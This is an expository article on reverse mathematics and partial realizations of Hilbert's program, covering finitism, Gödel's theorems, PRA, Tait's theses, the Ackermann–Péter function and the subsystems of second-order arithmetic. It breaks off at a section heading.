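# Reverse mathematics and partial realizations of Hilbert's program

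## What Hilbert wanted, what Gödel ruled out, and the partial goal that remains

Reverse mathematics is a branch of mathematical logic that determines which axioms a theorem needs. Mathematicians ordinarily deduce theorems from axioms. In reverse mathematics, they also assume a theorem, together with weak background axioms, and deduce a stronger axiom. The American logician Harvey Friedman began the subject in the 1970s. Its results bear on an older program, which the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) proposed in the early 1920s. Hilbert wanted to justify the mathematics of the infinite using only reasoning about finite objects. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, showed that nobody can do this for all of mathematics. But in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, the logician Stephen Simpson (1988) argued that a substantial portion of the program survives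 Gödel's theorems, and he used reverse mathematics to identify that portion.

### The dispute over the infinite

In the nineteenth century Karl Weierstrass rid calculus of infinitely small quantities by rewriting statements about them as statements about ordinary finite magnitudes. His version still treated infinite collections, such as all the real numbers, as finished totalities, and Georg Cantor went on to build a general theory of infinite sets. Contradictions then appeared, and the best known is the one Bertrand Russell found in 1902 in the system on which Gottlob Frege had hoped to base arithmetic. Some mathematicians concluded that the contradictions came from reasoning about infinite totalities as if they were large finite ones. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer built a rival mathematics, intuitionism, which does not assume that a statement about infinitely many things is either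 true or false, and around 1920 Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl sided with Brouwer. Hilbert replied with three talks in Hamburg in the summer of 1921, and Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* dates the mature program from them.

Hilbert agreed with his critics that physics shows no actual infinity anywhere, and that ordinary logic is no longer obviously justified when it is applied to infinite totalities. But he would not give up the results of infinitary mathematics. He planned to defend them by proving, with methods so elementary that even Brouwer would have to accept them, that its axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. He still had no such proof in 1927, when Brouwer remarked that, by Hilbert's own standard, nothing had yet been secured. *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), a historical note from Britain's Institute of Mathematics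 and its Applications, judges that Brouwer was right.

### Real and ideal statements

Finitary reasoning, in Hilbert's sense, deals with objects that a person can survey completely, such as a row of strokes. The numeral 2 abbreviates || and 3 abbreviates |||. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that joining these rows in either order gives the same row, which anyone can check by looking.

Existence claims are finitary as long as they come with a limit on the search. In *On the infinite*, Hilbert (1926) took the largest prime known at the time, a 39-digit number p. Euclid's argument shows that there is another prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, where p! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to p. This is shorthand for a very long but finite "or": p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is prime, and so on up to p! + 1. The statement that some prime is larger than p, with no upper limit, is weaker, but taken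 by itself it amounts to an infinite "or", so Hilbert did not consider it finitary.

General statements cause a different difficulty. A finitist can accept that a + 1 = 1 + a for any numeral a, taking this to mean that the equation will hold for whichever numeral is given. But the finitist cannot negate the statement, because the negation would mean that an exception exists somewhere among the infinitely many numerals, with no limit on the search for it. So the finitist also cannot assume that an equation either holds for every numeral or has a counterexample, a principle that classical analysis uses constantly.

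To keep the principle, Hilbert proposed adding to the finitary statements many others that have no finitary meaning of their own, so that ordinary logic would apply without exceptions. In his 1927 lecture *The Foundations of Mathematics*, he called the finitary statements "real" and the additional ones "ideal". He borrowed the word "ideal" from an established technique, in which geometers add points at infinity to the plane so that any two lines meet, including parallels, and algebraists add √−1 so that equations have the roots they should have.

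A sixteenth-century example shows what ideal elements can do. For a cubic equation of the form x³ = px + q, Girolamo Cardano had published the formula

$$x=\sqrt[3]{\tfrac{q}{2}+\sqrt{D}}+\sqrt[3]{\tfrac{q}{2}-\sqrt{D}},\qquad\text{where } D=\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right)^2-\left(\tfrac{p}{3}\right)^3$$

Take x³ = 15x + 4. Here (q/2)² is 4 and (p/3)³ is 125, so D is −121. The formula then calls for √−121, and no real number has a negative square. Sherry and Katz (2013), in *Infinitesimals, Imaginaries, Ideals, and Fictions*, describe why this puzzled Rafael Bombelli. He knew that the equation has three perfectly real roots: 4, −2 + √3 and −2 − √3. So he calculated with √−1 as if it were a number, using only the rule that its square is −1:

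$$(2+\sqrt{-1})^3 = 8+12\sqrt{-1}-6-\sqrt{-1} = 2+11\sqrt{-1} = 2+\sqrt{-121}$$

The first cube root in the formula is therefore 2 + √−1, and by the same calculation the second is 2 − √−1. When he added them, the imaginary parts cancelled and left 4, which is correct, since 64 = 60 + 4.

*From False Roots to Phasors* (2026), a history of negative and complex numbers, observes that Bombelli had made these quantities calculable without settling what they were. Sherry and Katz describe such calculations as paths, sometimes shortcuts, from one place among the real numbers to another. Hilbert hoped for something close to this from infinite sets. A proof might start from facts about whole numbers, pass through infinite objects, and end with a new fact about whole numbers.

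The comparison has a limit, though. Bombelli could check his answer by substituting 4 back into the equation. When a proof that uses infinite sets yields a statement about every whole number, nobody can check every case, so we need a reason to trust the method itself. Hilbert's only condition for using ideal elements was a proof that they bring no contradiction into the old domain.

### The program in three steps

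Simpson restates the program as three steps, and his version is convenient because each step later receives an exact mathematical counterpart.

1. Isolate the finitary part of mathematics, which does without infinite totalities but still suffices for elementary reasoning about numbers and about strings of symbols. This part needs no defence, since all scientific reasoning already depends on it.
2. Rebuild infinitary mathematics as one large formal system, with explicit axioms and explicit rules of inference, in which every statement is a string of symbols.
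3. Prove, by finitary reasoning alone, that the large system is consistent.

The formal system turns a question about the infinite into one about finite objects. Whatever its subject, a formal proof is a finite list of formulas that can be checked mechanically, line by line. Consistency means that no such list ends in 0 ≠ 0. Hilbert compared this with the irrationality of √2, which means that no two numerals a and b satisfy a² = 2b². Both are claims that no finite object of a certain kind exists, and elementary reasoning is enough to prove the one about √2.

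Hilbert also said that ideal formulas mean nothing in themselves, and critics concluded that he regarded mathematics as a game with marks on paper. Simpson thinks the remark did needless damage, since Hilbert's overall purpose was to give infinitary formulas meaning by tying them to finitary ones. Hilbert himself compared the situation to physics, where experiments test only certain consequences of a theory and nobody demands a separate test of every step in the derivation.

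### What a consistency proof would have achieved

A set of statements can be consistent without being true, as in a novel. For one class of statements, however, consistency is enough to guarantee truth.

Logicians sort arithmetical statements by the quantifiers ("for every", "there is") at the front. A Π⁰₁ sentence has the form "for every number x, A(x)", where a finite computation settles A(x) for any given x. An example is Fermat's last theorem, that aᵖ + bᵖ ≠ cᵖ for all positive whole numbers a, b and c and every exponent p greater than 2. (One number can code all four, so a single "for every" is enough.) A Π⁰₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that B(x, y)", where a finite computation settles B(x, y) for any given x and y. An example is Euclid's theorem that for every number there is a larger prime.

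A false Π⁰₁ sentence has a counterexample, a number for which the computation comes out wrong. If a Π⁰₂ sentence is false, some x has no suitable y, but a search through the candidates for y never ends, so it can't establish this.

Let T be the large formal system, and suppose that T proves a Π⁰₁ sentence "for every x, A(x)". For any number n, a finite computation decides whether A(n) holds. If the answer were no, the computation could be written out as a formal proof in T that A(n) is false, because T contains ordinary arithmetic. But T also proves A(n), as an instance of the general theorem. T would then prove both A(n) and its negation, which a consistency proof rules out. So A(n) holds for every n.

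Hilbert gave this argument in 1927 with Fermat's theorem as his example. Nobody had proved the theorem then, so he asked his audience to imagine a proof that used infinitary methods, and explained how a finitary consistency proof would convert it into a finitary one. The argument uses "either true or false" only for A(n) with a given n, which a finitist accepts. Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays later pointed out a second route, which Zach describes. The consistency proofs that Hilbert's school worked on were procedures for removing ideal elements from a formal proof step by step. Such a procedure can turn a proof of A(n) into a calculation showing that A(n) is true.

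The modern name for this outcome is conservation. Raatikainen (2003), in *Hilbert's Program Revisited*, gives the standard definition: a theory T is conservative over a theory F, for a class of sentences, if F proves every sentence of that class that T proves. T may still describe objects that F cannot, and its proofs may be much shorter. A result of Georg Kreisel's gives the exact connection with consistency. If T proves a Π⁰₁ sentence, then F together with Con(T), the sentence stating that T is consistent, proves it too. So if F proves Con(T), T is conservative over F for Π⁰₁ sentences.

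Historians disagree about how much of this Hilbert had in mind. Raatikainen quotes several passages from the 1920s to show that Hilbert explicitly demanded conservation. Zach replies in effect that Hilbert never clearly made conservation an aim for general statements. He reads the "real" statements of 1927 as variable-free ones such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. In most later work, including Raatikainen's and Simpson's, the real statements are the Π⁰₁ sentences. The argument from consistency to truth holds on either reading.

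One more notion belongs with conservation. Someone who uses a system T may also want to endorse it, and say in general that whatever T proves is true. Stated formally, this is the reflection principle for T, a scheme with one instance for each sentence φ:

> If T proves φ, then φ.

Consistency is a very small part of reflection. It is the instance in which φ is "0 = 1", which, because 0 = 1 is false, means only that T does not prove it. The argument about A(n) shows that consistency also yields every instance in which φ is a Π⁰₁ sentence, but it does not yield the rest. Reflection can also lead to a stronger system. In Kreisel's analysis of finitism, which Zach reports, a finitist who has shown that each instance of A(x) is provable may then accept A(x) itself as a new axiom. T cannot in general justify this step for itself, because by Löb's theorem of 1955 it proves "if T proves φ, then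 φ" only when it already proves φ. Researchers have since applied the theorem to AI systems reasoning about their successors.

### What Gödel's second theorem blocks

In 1928 Hilbert believed the work was nearly finished. He told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that his collaborators had established the consistency of number theory, and that for analysis only an elementary finiteness theorem was missing. In September 1930 Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg. It states that if a consistent formal system contains enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can recognize its axioms, then the system can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical sentence. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, soon wrote to Gödel with a corollary that Gödel had already found.

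That corollary is the second incompleteness theorem. Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. The consistency of T then becomes the arithmetical sentence "No number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1", written Con(T). A finite computation can check whether a given number codes such a proof, so Con(T) is a Π⁰₁ sentence. The theorem is that if T is consistent and meets the same conditions, and the coding expresses provability in a natural way, then T does not prove Con(T).

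Hilbert's third step fails if T can reproduce finitary reasoning. T was meant to contain all of mathematics, including elementary reasoning about strings, so a finitary proof that T is consistent could be rewritten as a proof inside T, and there is no such proof. At first both Gödel and Bernays allowed that some finitary arguments might resist formalization in T. Simpson excludes this possibility by adopting the usual identification of finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak theory of numbers and computable operations on them. For the large system he takes second-order arithmetic (Z₂), which describes natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Z₂ contains PRA, so PRA cannot prove the consistency of Z₂. Conservation also fails, because Z₂ proves that ordinary first-order arithmetic is consistent, a Π⁰₁ sentence that PRA does not prove.

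The theorem also shows why consistency alone would be a poor guarantee for anything beyond Π⁰₁ sentences. Suppose first-order arithmetic is consistent. Adding the axiom that first-order arithmetic is inconsistent gives a system that is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would yield a proof, within first-order arithmetic, of that theory's own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. Yet the new axiom is false, since it asserts that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in first-order arithmetic, and no such number exists. An assurance about Π⁰₂ sentences therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a direct proof that the system is conservative for them.

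Read literally, Hilbert's third step cannot be carried out even for modest systems. If PRA could prove the consistency of a system containing PRA, it would also prove its own. Conservation is not subject to the same obstacle. Suppose a finitary procedure turns any proof of a Π⁰₁ sentence in a stronger system T into a proof of the same sentence in PRA. Given a proof of 0 = 1 in T, the procedure would return a proof of 0 = 1 in PRA. Hence if PRA is consistent, so is T. Raatikainen argues that, strictly speaking, Hilbert's method of eliminating ideal elements was meant to establish this conditional. The finitist, who already trusts PRA, takes on no further risk by using T. According to Simpson, PRA can itself verify such a reduction for WKL₀, a system that adds to computable mathematics a principle about infinite paths through trees.

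### Two questions

In a talk at the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians, Friedman asked for "the proper axioms to use in carrying out proofs of particular theorems". Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, identifies this talk as the introduction of reverse mathematics. Proper axioms must do more than suffice to prove a theorem, since nearly any theorem follows from strong enough assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) explains the idea with Euclid's parallel postulate. Given Euclid's other postulates, the parallel postulate implies the Pythagorean theorem, and the theorem implies the parallel postulate. Anyone who accepts the theorem and the other postulates must therefore accept the parallel postulate too. Logicians call the proof of the axiom from the theorem a reversal, and Friedman proposed to look for reversals across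 ordinary mathematics.

Simpson raised the other question at a symposium called "Hilbert's Program Sixty Years Later" in Washington on 29 December 1985, and published it in 1988. Given that infinitary mathematics as a whole has no finitary reduction, how much of it can mathematicians develop in subsystems of Z₂ that are conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences? He called a theorem provable in such a system finitistically reducible.

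Answers to Friedman's question help answer Simpson's. If a theorem needs only the axioms of a conservative system, it has the kind of justification Hilbert wanted, even when its usual proof uses much stronger principles. If the theorem and a weak base theory together prove that PRA is consistent, then no conservative system containing that base theory can prove the theorem.

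## Deciding what counts as finitary reasoning

Hilbert never defined exactly which reasoning counts as finitary. In 1939 he and Bernays described the word "finitary" as a guideline, which settles many cases but is not a precise definition. Simpson observes that the full program did not need one. Hilbert meant to produce a single consistency proof in which every step was obviously finitary, and readers could have accepted it without knowing which other steps might also qualify.

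A partial realization needs a boundary between finitary and non-finitary reasoning, because it separates the theorems that have a finitary reduction from those that have none. To show that PRA justifies a theorem in Hilbert's sense, it is enough that everything in PRA is finitary. But to show that a theorem has no finitary justification, one must also know that all finitary reasoning can be carried out in PRA.

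### Primitive recursion

PRA is a theory of functions that a person can compute by repeating a step a known number of times. Start with 0 and the successor operation, which takes a number x to the next number, x′. Two equations define addition, two more define multiplication as repeated addition, and another two define exponentiation as repeated multiplication:

$$x+0=x,\qquad x+y'=(x+y)'$$

$$x\cdot 0=0,\qquad x\cdot y'=(x\cdot y)+x$$

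$$x^0=1,\qquad x^{y'}=x^y\cdot x$$

The second equation in each pair reduces the problem to the same problem with a smaller y. For example, 2³ becomes 2²·2, then (2¹·2)·2, then ((2⁰·2)·2)·2, which is 8.

The general pattern, primitive recursion, defines a new function f from functions g and h that are already available:

$$f(x,0)=g(x),\qquad f(x,y')=h(x,y,f(x,y))$$

A function is primitive recursive if it can be built from zero, successor and the functions that return one of their arguments, using finitely many steps of substitution and recursion, where recursion defines each value of a function from the previous one. In programming terms, it can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, with no open-ended searches.

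Hilbert and Bernays explained in 1934 why a finitist can trust this pattern (translated in Zach 1998, *Numbers and Functions in Hilbert's Finitism*). The computation takes the numeral y apart one stroke at a time, and this must end, just as putting the numeral together did. The pattern also covers properties of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* gives the example of being prime. A finitist may speak of primes because a primitive recursive function turns a numeral into 1 if it is prime and into 11 if it is not.

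### The system PRA

The language of PRA has variables for numbers, the symbols 0, ′ and =, a symbol for every primitive recursive function, and the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". It has no quantifiers. The axioms are those of propositional logic and equality, the defining equations of every function, and two facts about successor: 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. There is also a rule of induction:

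> From A(0) and A(x) → A(x′), infer A(x).

Here A must be a formula of PRA, so it has no quantifiers, and a finite computation can decide whether it holds for any given number. For example, the definition of addition gives x + 0 = x but not 0 + x = x, which we can prove with the rule. When x = 0, the two equations are the same. If 0 + x = x, then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′. By induction, 0 + x = x.

A free variable in a theorem of PRA stands for any numeral, which is how PRA expresses a Π⁰₁ sentence without "for every". To prove a Π⁰₂ sentence, "for every x there is a y such that B(x, y)", one has to supply a primitive recursive function f and prove B(x, f(x)). For Euclid's theorem, f(x) can be the least prime between x + 1 and x! + 1.

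Many logicians prefer a version of PRA with quantifiers and ordinary logic, in which induction still applies only to quantifier-free formulas. Schirn and Niebergall note in *Finitism = PRA?* (2005) that this version proves the same formulas of PRA's own language as PRA does.

### Tait's two theses

The philosopher William Tait argued in his 1981 paper *Finitism* that PRA captures finitary reasoning completely. He made one claim about functions and one about theorems:

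- The finitist functions are precisely the primitive recursive functions.
- The finitist theorems are precisely the Π⁰₁ sentences provable in PRA.

Tait regarded finitism as the minimum that any non-trivial reasoning about numbers presupposes. Feferman and Strahm set out his argument in *Unfolding finitist arithmetic* (2010). A finitist rejects all infinite totalities, including a function conceived as an infinite table of arguments and values. A function must instead be given by a rule of computation, together with a finitary proof that the rule produces a value for any given argument. Suppose g and h meet this condition, and f is defined from them by primitive recursion. Then f(x, y) reduces to f(x, y − 1), and the sequence y, y − 1, y − 2, … ends at 0, so f meets the condition too. In *Remarks on finitism* (2002), Tait added that this follows from what we mean by finite iteration, and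 not from any intuition of rows of strokes.

That argument shows only that primitive recursive functions are finitary. Tait did not think anyone could prove the converse, since "finitist function" is not an exact notion. He compared his position with Church's thesis, which identifies the functions that a person could compute by following a rule with those that a Turing machine can compute. Such a thesis gains support as proposed counterexamples fail. Tait argued that every plausible candidate for a further finitist function either uses something non-finitary or turns out to be primitive recursive after all. (He was describing finitism from outside, since a finitist has no general notion of a function.)

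### The Ackermann–Péter function

The best-known candidate comes from Wilhelm Ackermann, a member of Hilbert's school, who discovered a function of this kind in 1928. Rózsa Péter simplified it in 1935, and Raphael Robinson simplified it again in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on reverse mathematics, gives three equations for it. They are easiest to read if π(i, x) is entry x in row i of a table. Row 0 simply adds one:

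$$\pi(0,x)=x+1$$

Every later row begins with the value that the row above it has at 1:

$$\pi(i+1,0)=\pi(i,1)$$

To find the next entry in a row, take the entry just before it and look up the row above at that place:

$$\pi(i+1,x+1)=\pi(i,\pi(i+1,x))$$

For example, π(1, 0) = π(0, 1) = 2, and so π(1, 1) = π(0, π(1, 0)) = π(0, 2) = 3. Continuing in this way gives:

| i | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | General formula |
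|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | x + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | x + 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2x + 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 2^(x+3) − 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65,536 − 3 | a tower of x + 3 twos, minus 3 |

The last number shown has 19,729 digits. To find π(i + 1, x), one starts with 1 and applies row i to it x + 1 times. A single primitive recursion therefore produces each row from the one above, so every row is primitive recursive. But no primitive recursive function gives all the rows at once, because for every primitive recursive function f there is a row k such that f(x) < π(k, x) for all x. (If f has several arguments, x is the largest of them.) The proof is by induction on the construction of f and uses the fact that π increases in both arguments.

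- **Starting functions.** Zero, successor and the functions that pick out an argument all stay below row 1, which is x + 2.
- **Substitution.** If g and h stay below row k, then g(h(x)) < π(k, π(k, x)). This is less than π(k, π(k + 1, x)), which equals π(k + 1, x + 1) and is at most π(k + 2, x). So the combined function stays below row k + 2.
- **Primitive recursion.** If g and h stay below row k, then f(x, y) < π(k + 1, x + y). This holds for y = 0, since f(x, 0) = g(x). If it holds for y, then f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y)) < π(k, π(k + 1, x + y)) = π(k + 1, x + y + 1). Because x + y is at most twice the larger argument, it stays below row 2, and the substitution step then puts f below some later row.

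Suppose π were primitive recursive. Then π(x, x) would be too, so for some k, π(x, x) < π(k, x) would hold for every x. Taking x = k gives π(k, k) < π(k, k), which is impossible.

Anyone can compute π(i, x) by following the equations, but to certify the whole function as finitary, one has to show that every row gives a value for every x. A finitist can do this for row 100 by writing out a hundred definitions. For all rows at once, the natural proof is by induction on i, applied to the statement "for every x there is a y such that π(i, x) = y". This statement contains two unbounded quantifiers, and PRA allows none in an induction.

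Bernays did not see this as an obstacle. In a 1970 letter to Gödel, which Zach quotes, he wrote that computing such a value comes down to several primitive recursions, and that one of the arguments determines how many. He considered this finitary in the same sense as primitive recursion. So the dispute is whether "carry out i primitive recursions, whatever i may be" is a single finitary instruction or a generalization about infinitely many functions.

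### Wider and narrower boundaries

Georg Kreisel extended finitary reasoning much further, up to the strength of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of numbers, which allows induction for formulas with any number of quantifiers over numbers. His argument uses ordinals, which measure the length of orderings that contain no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers in their usual order have length ω. Infinitely many copies of them, one after another, have length ω². The sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … has the limit ε₀.

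As Feferman and Strahm describe it, Kreisel proposed that a finitist who can visualize how an ordering is built can also visualize an infinite row of copies of it, and can repeat a familiar operation along it. He set up a sequence of quantifier-free systems, one for each ordinal. The finitist may move to a later system only after proving, in an earlier one, that all smaller ordinals can be visualized in this way. Kreisel stated that this process reaches exactly the ordinals below ε₀, and the systems together are as strong as PA.

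Feferman and Strahm tried to find out what separates Kreisel's account of finitism from Tait's. They began with a basic system of finitist arithmetic that has "and", "or" and "there is", but no "for every", and asked which further operations and principles someone who accepts it ought to accept. This led to a system equivalent to PRA. They then added a version of the Bar Rule, which permits induction along an ordering once someone has shown that it has no infinite descending sequence. With this rule, the same process led to a system equivalent to PA. They did not argue for either system as the limit of finitism. Gödel had described finitism narrowly in lectures of the 1930s, but in a 1969 letter to Bernays he considered the idea that a suitable Bar Rule comes close to finitism.

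Other critics think PRA is already too strong. Charles Parsons argued that Hilbert's intuition of concrete signs supports addition and multiplication, but not exponentiation. One of his reasons is that proving exponentiation always gives a value takes stronger principles than proving the same for the simpler operations. Zach replies that this reasoning would also count against multiplication, because nobody can prove, using addition alone, that multiplication always gives a value.

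Ganea (2010), in *Two (or Three) Notions of Finitism*, takes strings of symbols as basic and allows two principles for handling them, a replacement principle drawn from Hilbert and a counting principle inspired by Tait. He suggests that all of finitary arithmetic lies strictly within the theory of the Kalmár elementary functions. These functions include iterated exponentials of any fixed height, but not the function that takes x to a tower of x twos. That function is primitive recursive, so on Ganea's view Tait's boundary is too generous.

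### An objection based on Gödel's theorem

Schirn and Niebergall question both of Tait's claims. They dispute his claim about functions by arguing that for Hilbert and Bernays a function sign had meaning only as part of a computation with a given numeral, whereas mathematicians usually understand a primitive recursive function as an infinite set. They concede that primitive recursive functions might still be a useful mathematical reconstruction of what a finitist does.

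Schirn and Niebergall's objection to the claim about theorems is more serious. Tait explained a finitist proof of "for every x, F(x)" as a function that produces, for each number n, a proof of F(n). Schirn and Niebergall read this as a rule of inference: if a primitive recursive function produces a finitary proof of F(n) for every n, one may conclude "for every x, F(x)". Let F(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PRA. For each n, PRA can prove F(n) by a finite computation, and a primitive recursive function can produce all these proofs. The rule then lets one conclude that PRA is consistent, which PRA does not prove. Schirn and Niebergall show that the same difficulty arises for any system whose axioms can be listed by a mechanical procedure, so replacing PRA with a stronger system of this kind would not help.

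They also consider reading Tait's explanation as a mere definition, where "for every x, F(x)" abbreviates the claim that each instance has a proof. This reading removes the contradiction but leaves no account of how a finitist proves an ordinary general statement.

How damaging this result is depends on whether a finitist may infer that every instance is true from the fact that each instance has a proof. Kreisel allowed his finitist to make this inference, which is a form of reflection. Schirn and Niebergall consider it unacceptable from Hilbert's finitary point of view, and use it only because they think Tait is committed to it. PRA therefore remains a possible boundary of finitary reasoning, but only for someone who rejects the inference.

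### What Hilbert's school actually used

All these arguments concern what finitism ought to mean. The historical evidence suggests that Hilbert and his collaborators accepted as finitary some methods that go beyond PRA.

The consistency proofs themselves pushed them in that direction. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains Hilbert's method in its simplest case. The ideal part of the system contains terms that stand for "the least number with property A, if there is one". If a formal proof contains only one such term, Hilbert first replaces it everywhere by 0. Either all the axioms about the term become true numerical statements, or a false one provides a number k that has the property although 0 does not. In that case, he tests 1, 2, and so on up to k, and replaces the term by the first number that has the property. This second attempt always succeeds. When a proof contains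 several such terms, nested inside one another, correcting one value can make another wrong, so the method also requires a proof that the corrections eventually stop.

Ackermann's attempts at consistency proofs used induction along orderings longer than the natural numbers and definitions that are not primitive recursive. Zach (2003) finds in *The practice of finitism* that Ackermann's colleagues accepted these methods as finitary at the time. Hilbert's school also accepted a consistency proof for a system corresponding to PRA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any such proof must use principles stronger than PRA. In 1939 Hilbert and Bernays wrote of "methods of finitistic mathematics which go beyond recursive number theory", giving nested recursions like Ackermann's as an example.

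Kreisel had relied on a different passage, in *On the infinite*, where Hilbert explicitly discusses Ackermann's function. Tait replied that Hilbert introduced it there using functions that take other functions as arguments, which are not finitary. Zach points out that the function can also be defined by a nested recursion on two numbers, as in the equations above. He thinks Hilbert's original finitism of the early 1920s probably did not go beyond primitive recursion, and that Hilbert later, and Bernays in particular, went further.

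Tait has largely conceded the historical point. In *Finitism and primitive recursive arithmetic* (2021), a message to a mailing list for logicians, he wrote that Zach had shown Tait's case about Hilbert to be overstated. In the same exchange, Zach agreed that PRA is the best analysis of what Hilbert should have meant.

### What the choice changes

Gödel's second theorem rules out the full program wherever the boundary of finitary reasoning is drawn. The boundary does matter for partial realizations, but widening it preserves the positive results, because whatever reduces to PRA also reduces to any stronger finitary theory. Simpson's positive claims therefore still hold even if Hilbert's own finitism was broader than Tait's.

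If Ganea is right, however, reducing a theory to PRA is not enough to justify it finitarily. Even RCA₀, the usual base theory of reverse mathematics, which asserts only that computable sets exist, proves that every primitive recursive function has a value for every input. Some of those functions would lie outside finitism, so a finitary justification would have to start from weaker systems.

Admitting the Ackermann–Péter function would slightly extend what counts as finitary reasoning. Simpson replies that reverse mathematics "seems to indicate" that this would not significantly enlarge the class of reducible theorems. His survey of the subject suggests that this is because theorems tend to cluster at a few systems, and the next main one above WKL₀ is ACA₀. ACA₀ asserts the existence of every set definable by quantifying over numbers alone, and it proves everything that PA does, which is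 far more than one additional function would supply.

Under Kreisel's boundary, every theorem provable in ACA₀ would count as reducible, because ACA₀ proves no sentence of first-order arithmetic that PA cannot prove. One of these theorems is the Ascoli lemma, a standard tool for extracting a convergent subsequence from a sequence of functions. Simpson reports that the lemma is equivalent to ACA₀, so it is not finitarily reducible if the boundary is PRA.

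## Choosing a formal language, a base theory and a way of coding

The Ascoli lemma is about sequences of functions on the real numbers, and PRA cannot express real numbers or functions on them. To find out which axioms such a theorem needs, logicians must first choose a language in which to state it, a base theory in which to compare it with possible axioms, and a way of coding real numbers and functions as simpler objects.

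### Second-order arithmetic

Reverse mathematics mostly uses the language of second-order arithmetic. Its number variables, such as m and n, range over the natural numbers, and its set variables, such as X and Y, range over sets of natural numbers. The other symbols are 0, 1, +, ×, =, < and ∈, where n ∈ X means that n belongs to X. The language has no variables for sets of sets. Simpson (2006), in *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, chose it as the weakest language that can express most of ordinary mathematics, by which he means the branches that do not depend on abstract set theory, such as number theory, calculus and the algebra of countable structures.

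The full system, Z₂, has three groups of axioms:

- **Basic axioms.** These are the usual equations for addition and multiplication, together with simple facts about successor and order.
- **Induction axiom.** If 0 is in X, and n + 1 is in X whenever n is, then every number is in X.
- **Comprehension scheme.** For every formula φ(n) that does not mention X, there is a set X containing exactly the numbers that satisfy φ:

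$$\exists X\,\forall n\,(n\in X\leftrightarrow\varphi(n))$$

If φ(n) is "there is an m such that m + m = n", comprehension gives the set of even numbers. The formula may also mention sets that are already available, so "n is not in Y" gives the complement of Y. But it can't mention X, the set being defined, because "n is not in X" would then define a set that contains a number exactly when it doesn't.

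In Z₂, φ may be any formula of the language, including one that quantifies over all sets of numbers. The subsystems of Z₂ allow fewer formulas, so they prove the existence of fewer sets. This also limits what they can prove by induction. The induction axiom applies only to sets, so to use it for a property, a system must first prove that the numbers with that property form a set.

### What a base theory must do

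If a base theory already proves two theorems, it also proves that they are equivalent, but only trivially, since any two provable statements are equivalent. Over Z₂, for instance, nearly all the theorems of a calculus textbook are equivalent to one another. A useful base theory must therefore be too weak to prove the theorems under study. But as Eastaugh points out, it must also be strong enough to code the objects that the theorems are about and to prove the equivalences.

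The standard choice is RCA₀. Its definition uses two kinds of formula. A Σ⁰₁ formula has the form "there is an x such that θ(x, n)", and a Π⁰₁ formula has the form "for every x, θ(x, n)". In both, θ has no set quantifiers, and all its number quantifiers have limits, as in "for some y less than x". RCA₀ consists of the basic axioms and two schemes:

- **Σ⁰₁ induction.** If φ is a Σ⁰₁ formula, φ(0) holds, and φ(n) always implies φ(n + 1), then φ(n) holds for every n.
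- **Recursive comprehension.** If a Σ⁰₁ formula φ and a Π⁰₁ formula ψ hold for exactly the same numbers, then the set of those numbers exists.

"Recursive" is an older word for "computable", and the scheme covers exactly the sets that a computer program could decide. To find out whether n belongs to X, the program searches simultaneously for an x that makes φ(n) true and an x that makes ψ(n) false. Because φ and ψ agree, exactly one search succeeds. If the formulas mention a given set Y, the program may look up which numbers belong to Y.

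The subscript 0 means that the system restricts induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that RCA₀ needs Σ⁰₁ induction as a separate scheme because it would be too weak to do much mathematics with the induction axiom alone.

### The four stronger systems

WKL₀ is RCA₀ plus weak König's lemma. In this context, a tree is a set of finite sequences of 0s and 1s such that, whenever a sequence is in the set, so are all its initial segments. If 011 is in the tree, for example, then so are 01, 0 and the empty sequence. A path is an infinite sequence whose finite initial segments all belong to the tree. Weak König's lemma is the following statement:

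> Every infinite tree of finite 0–1 sequences has a path.

The usual proof builds the path one digit at a time. At each stage, infinitely many sequences in the tree extend the part built so far, so infinitely many must continue with 0 or infinitely many must continue with 1. We choose a digit for which this is true, but the proof gives no method for choosing it. A finite search may show that one side of the tree is finite, but it can never show that a side is infinite.

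ACA₀ has comprehension for every arithmetical formula, meaning every formula without set quantifiers. Such a formula may contain any number of quantifiers over numbers and may refer to given sets. ACA₀ proves the existence of the halting set K, which contains the code number of each program that eventually stops when given its own code number as input. K is defined by a Σ⁰₁ formula, since the definition requires only that there be a step at which the program stops. Turing showed that no program can decide which numbers belong to K. ACA₀ also proves induction for every arithmetical formula, by forming the set of numbers that satisfy the formula and applying the induction axiom to it.

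ATR₀ adds arithmetical transfinite recursion to ACA₀. This axiom lets us repeat any arithmetical construction of sets along any well-ordering of natural numbers, that is, any ordering with no infinite descending sequence. Each stage can use the results of earlier stages.

Π¹₁-CA₀ allows comprehension for formulas of the form "for every set Y, θ(Y, n)", where θ is arithmetical. A definition in this system may therefore refer to all sets of natural numbers, including the set it defines. Each of the five systems proves everything the weaker ones prove, and more.

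### Models with the ordinary natural numbers

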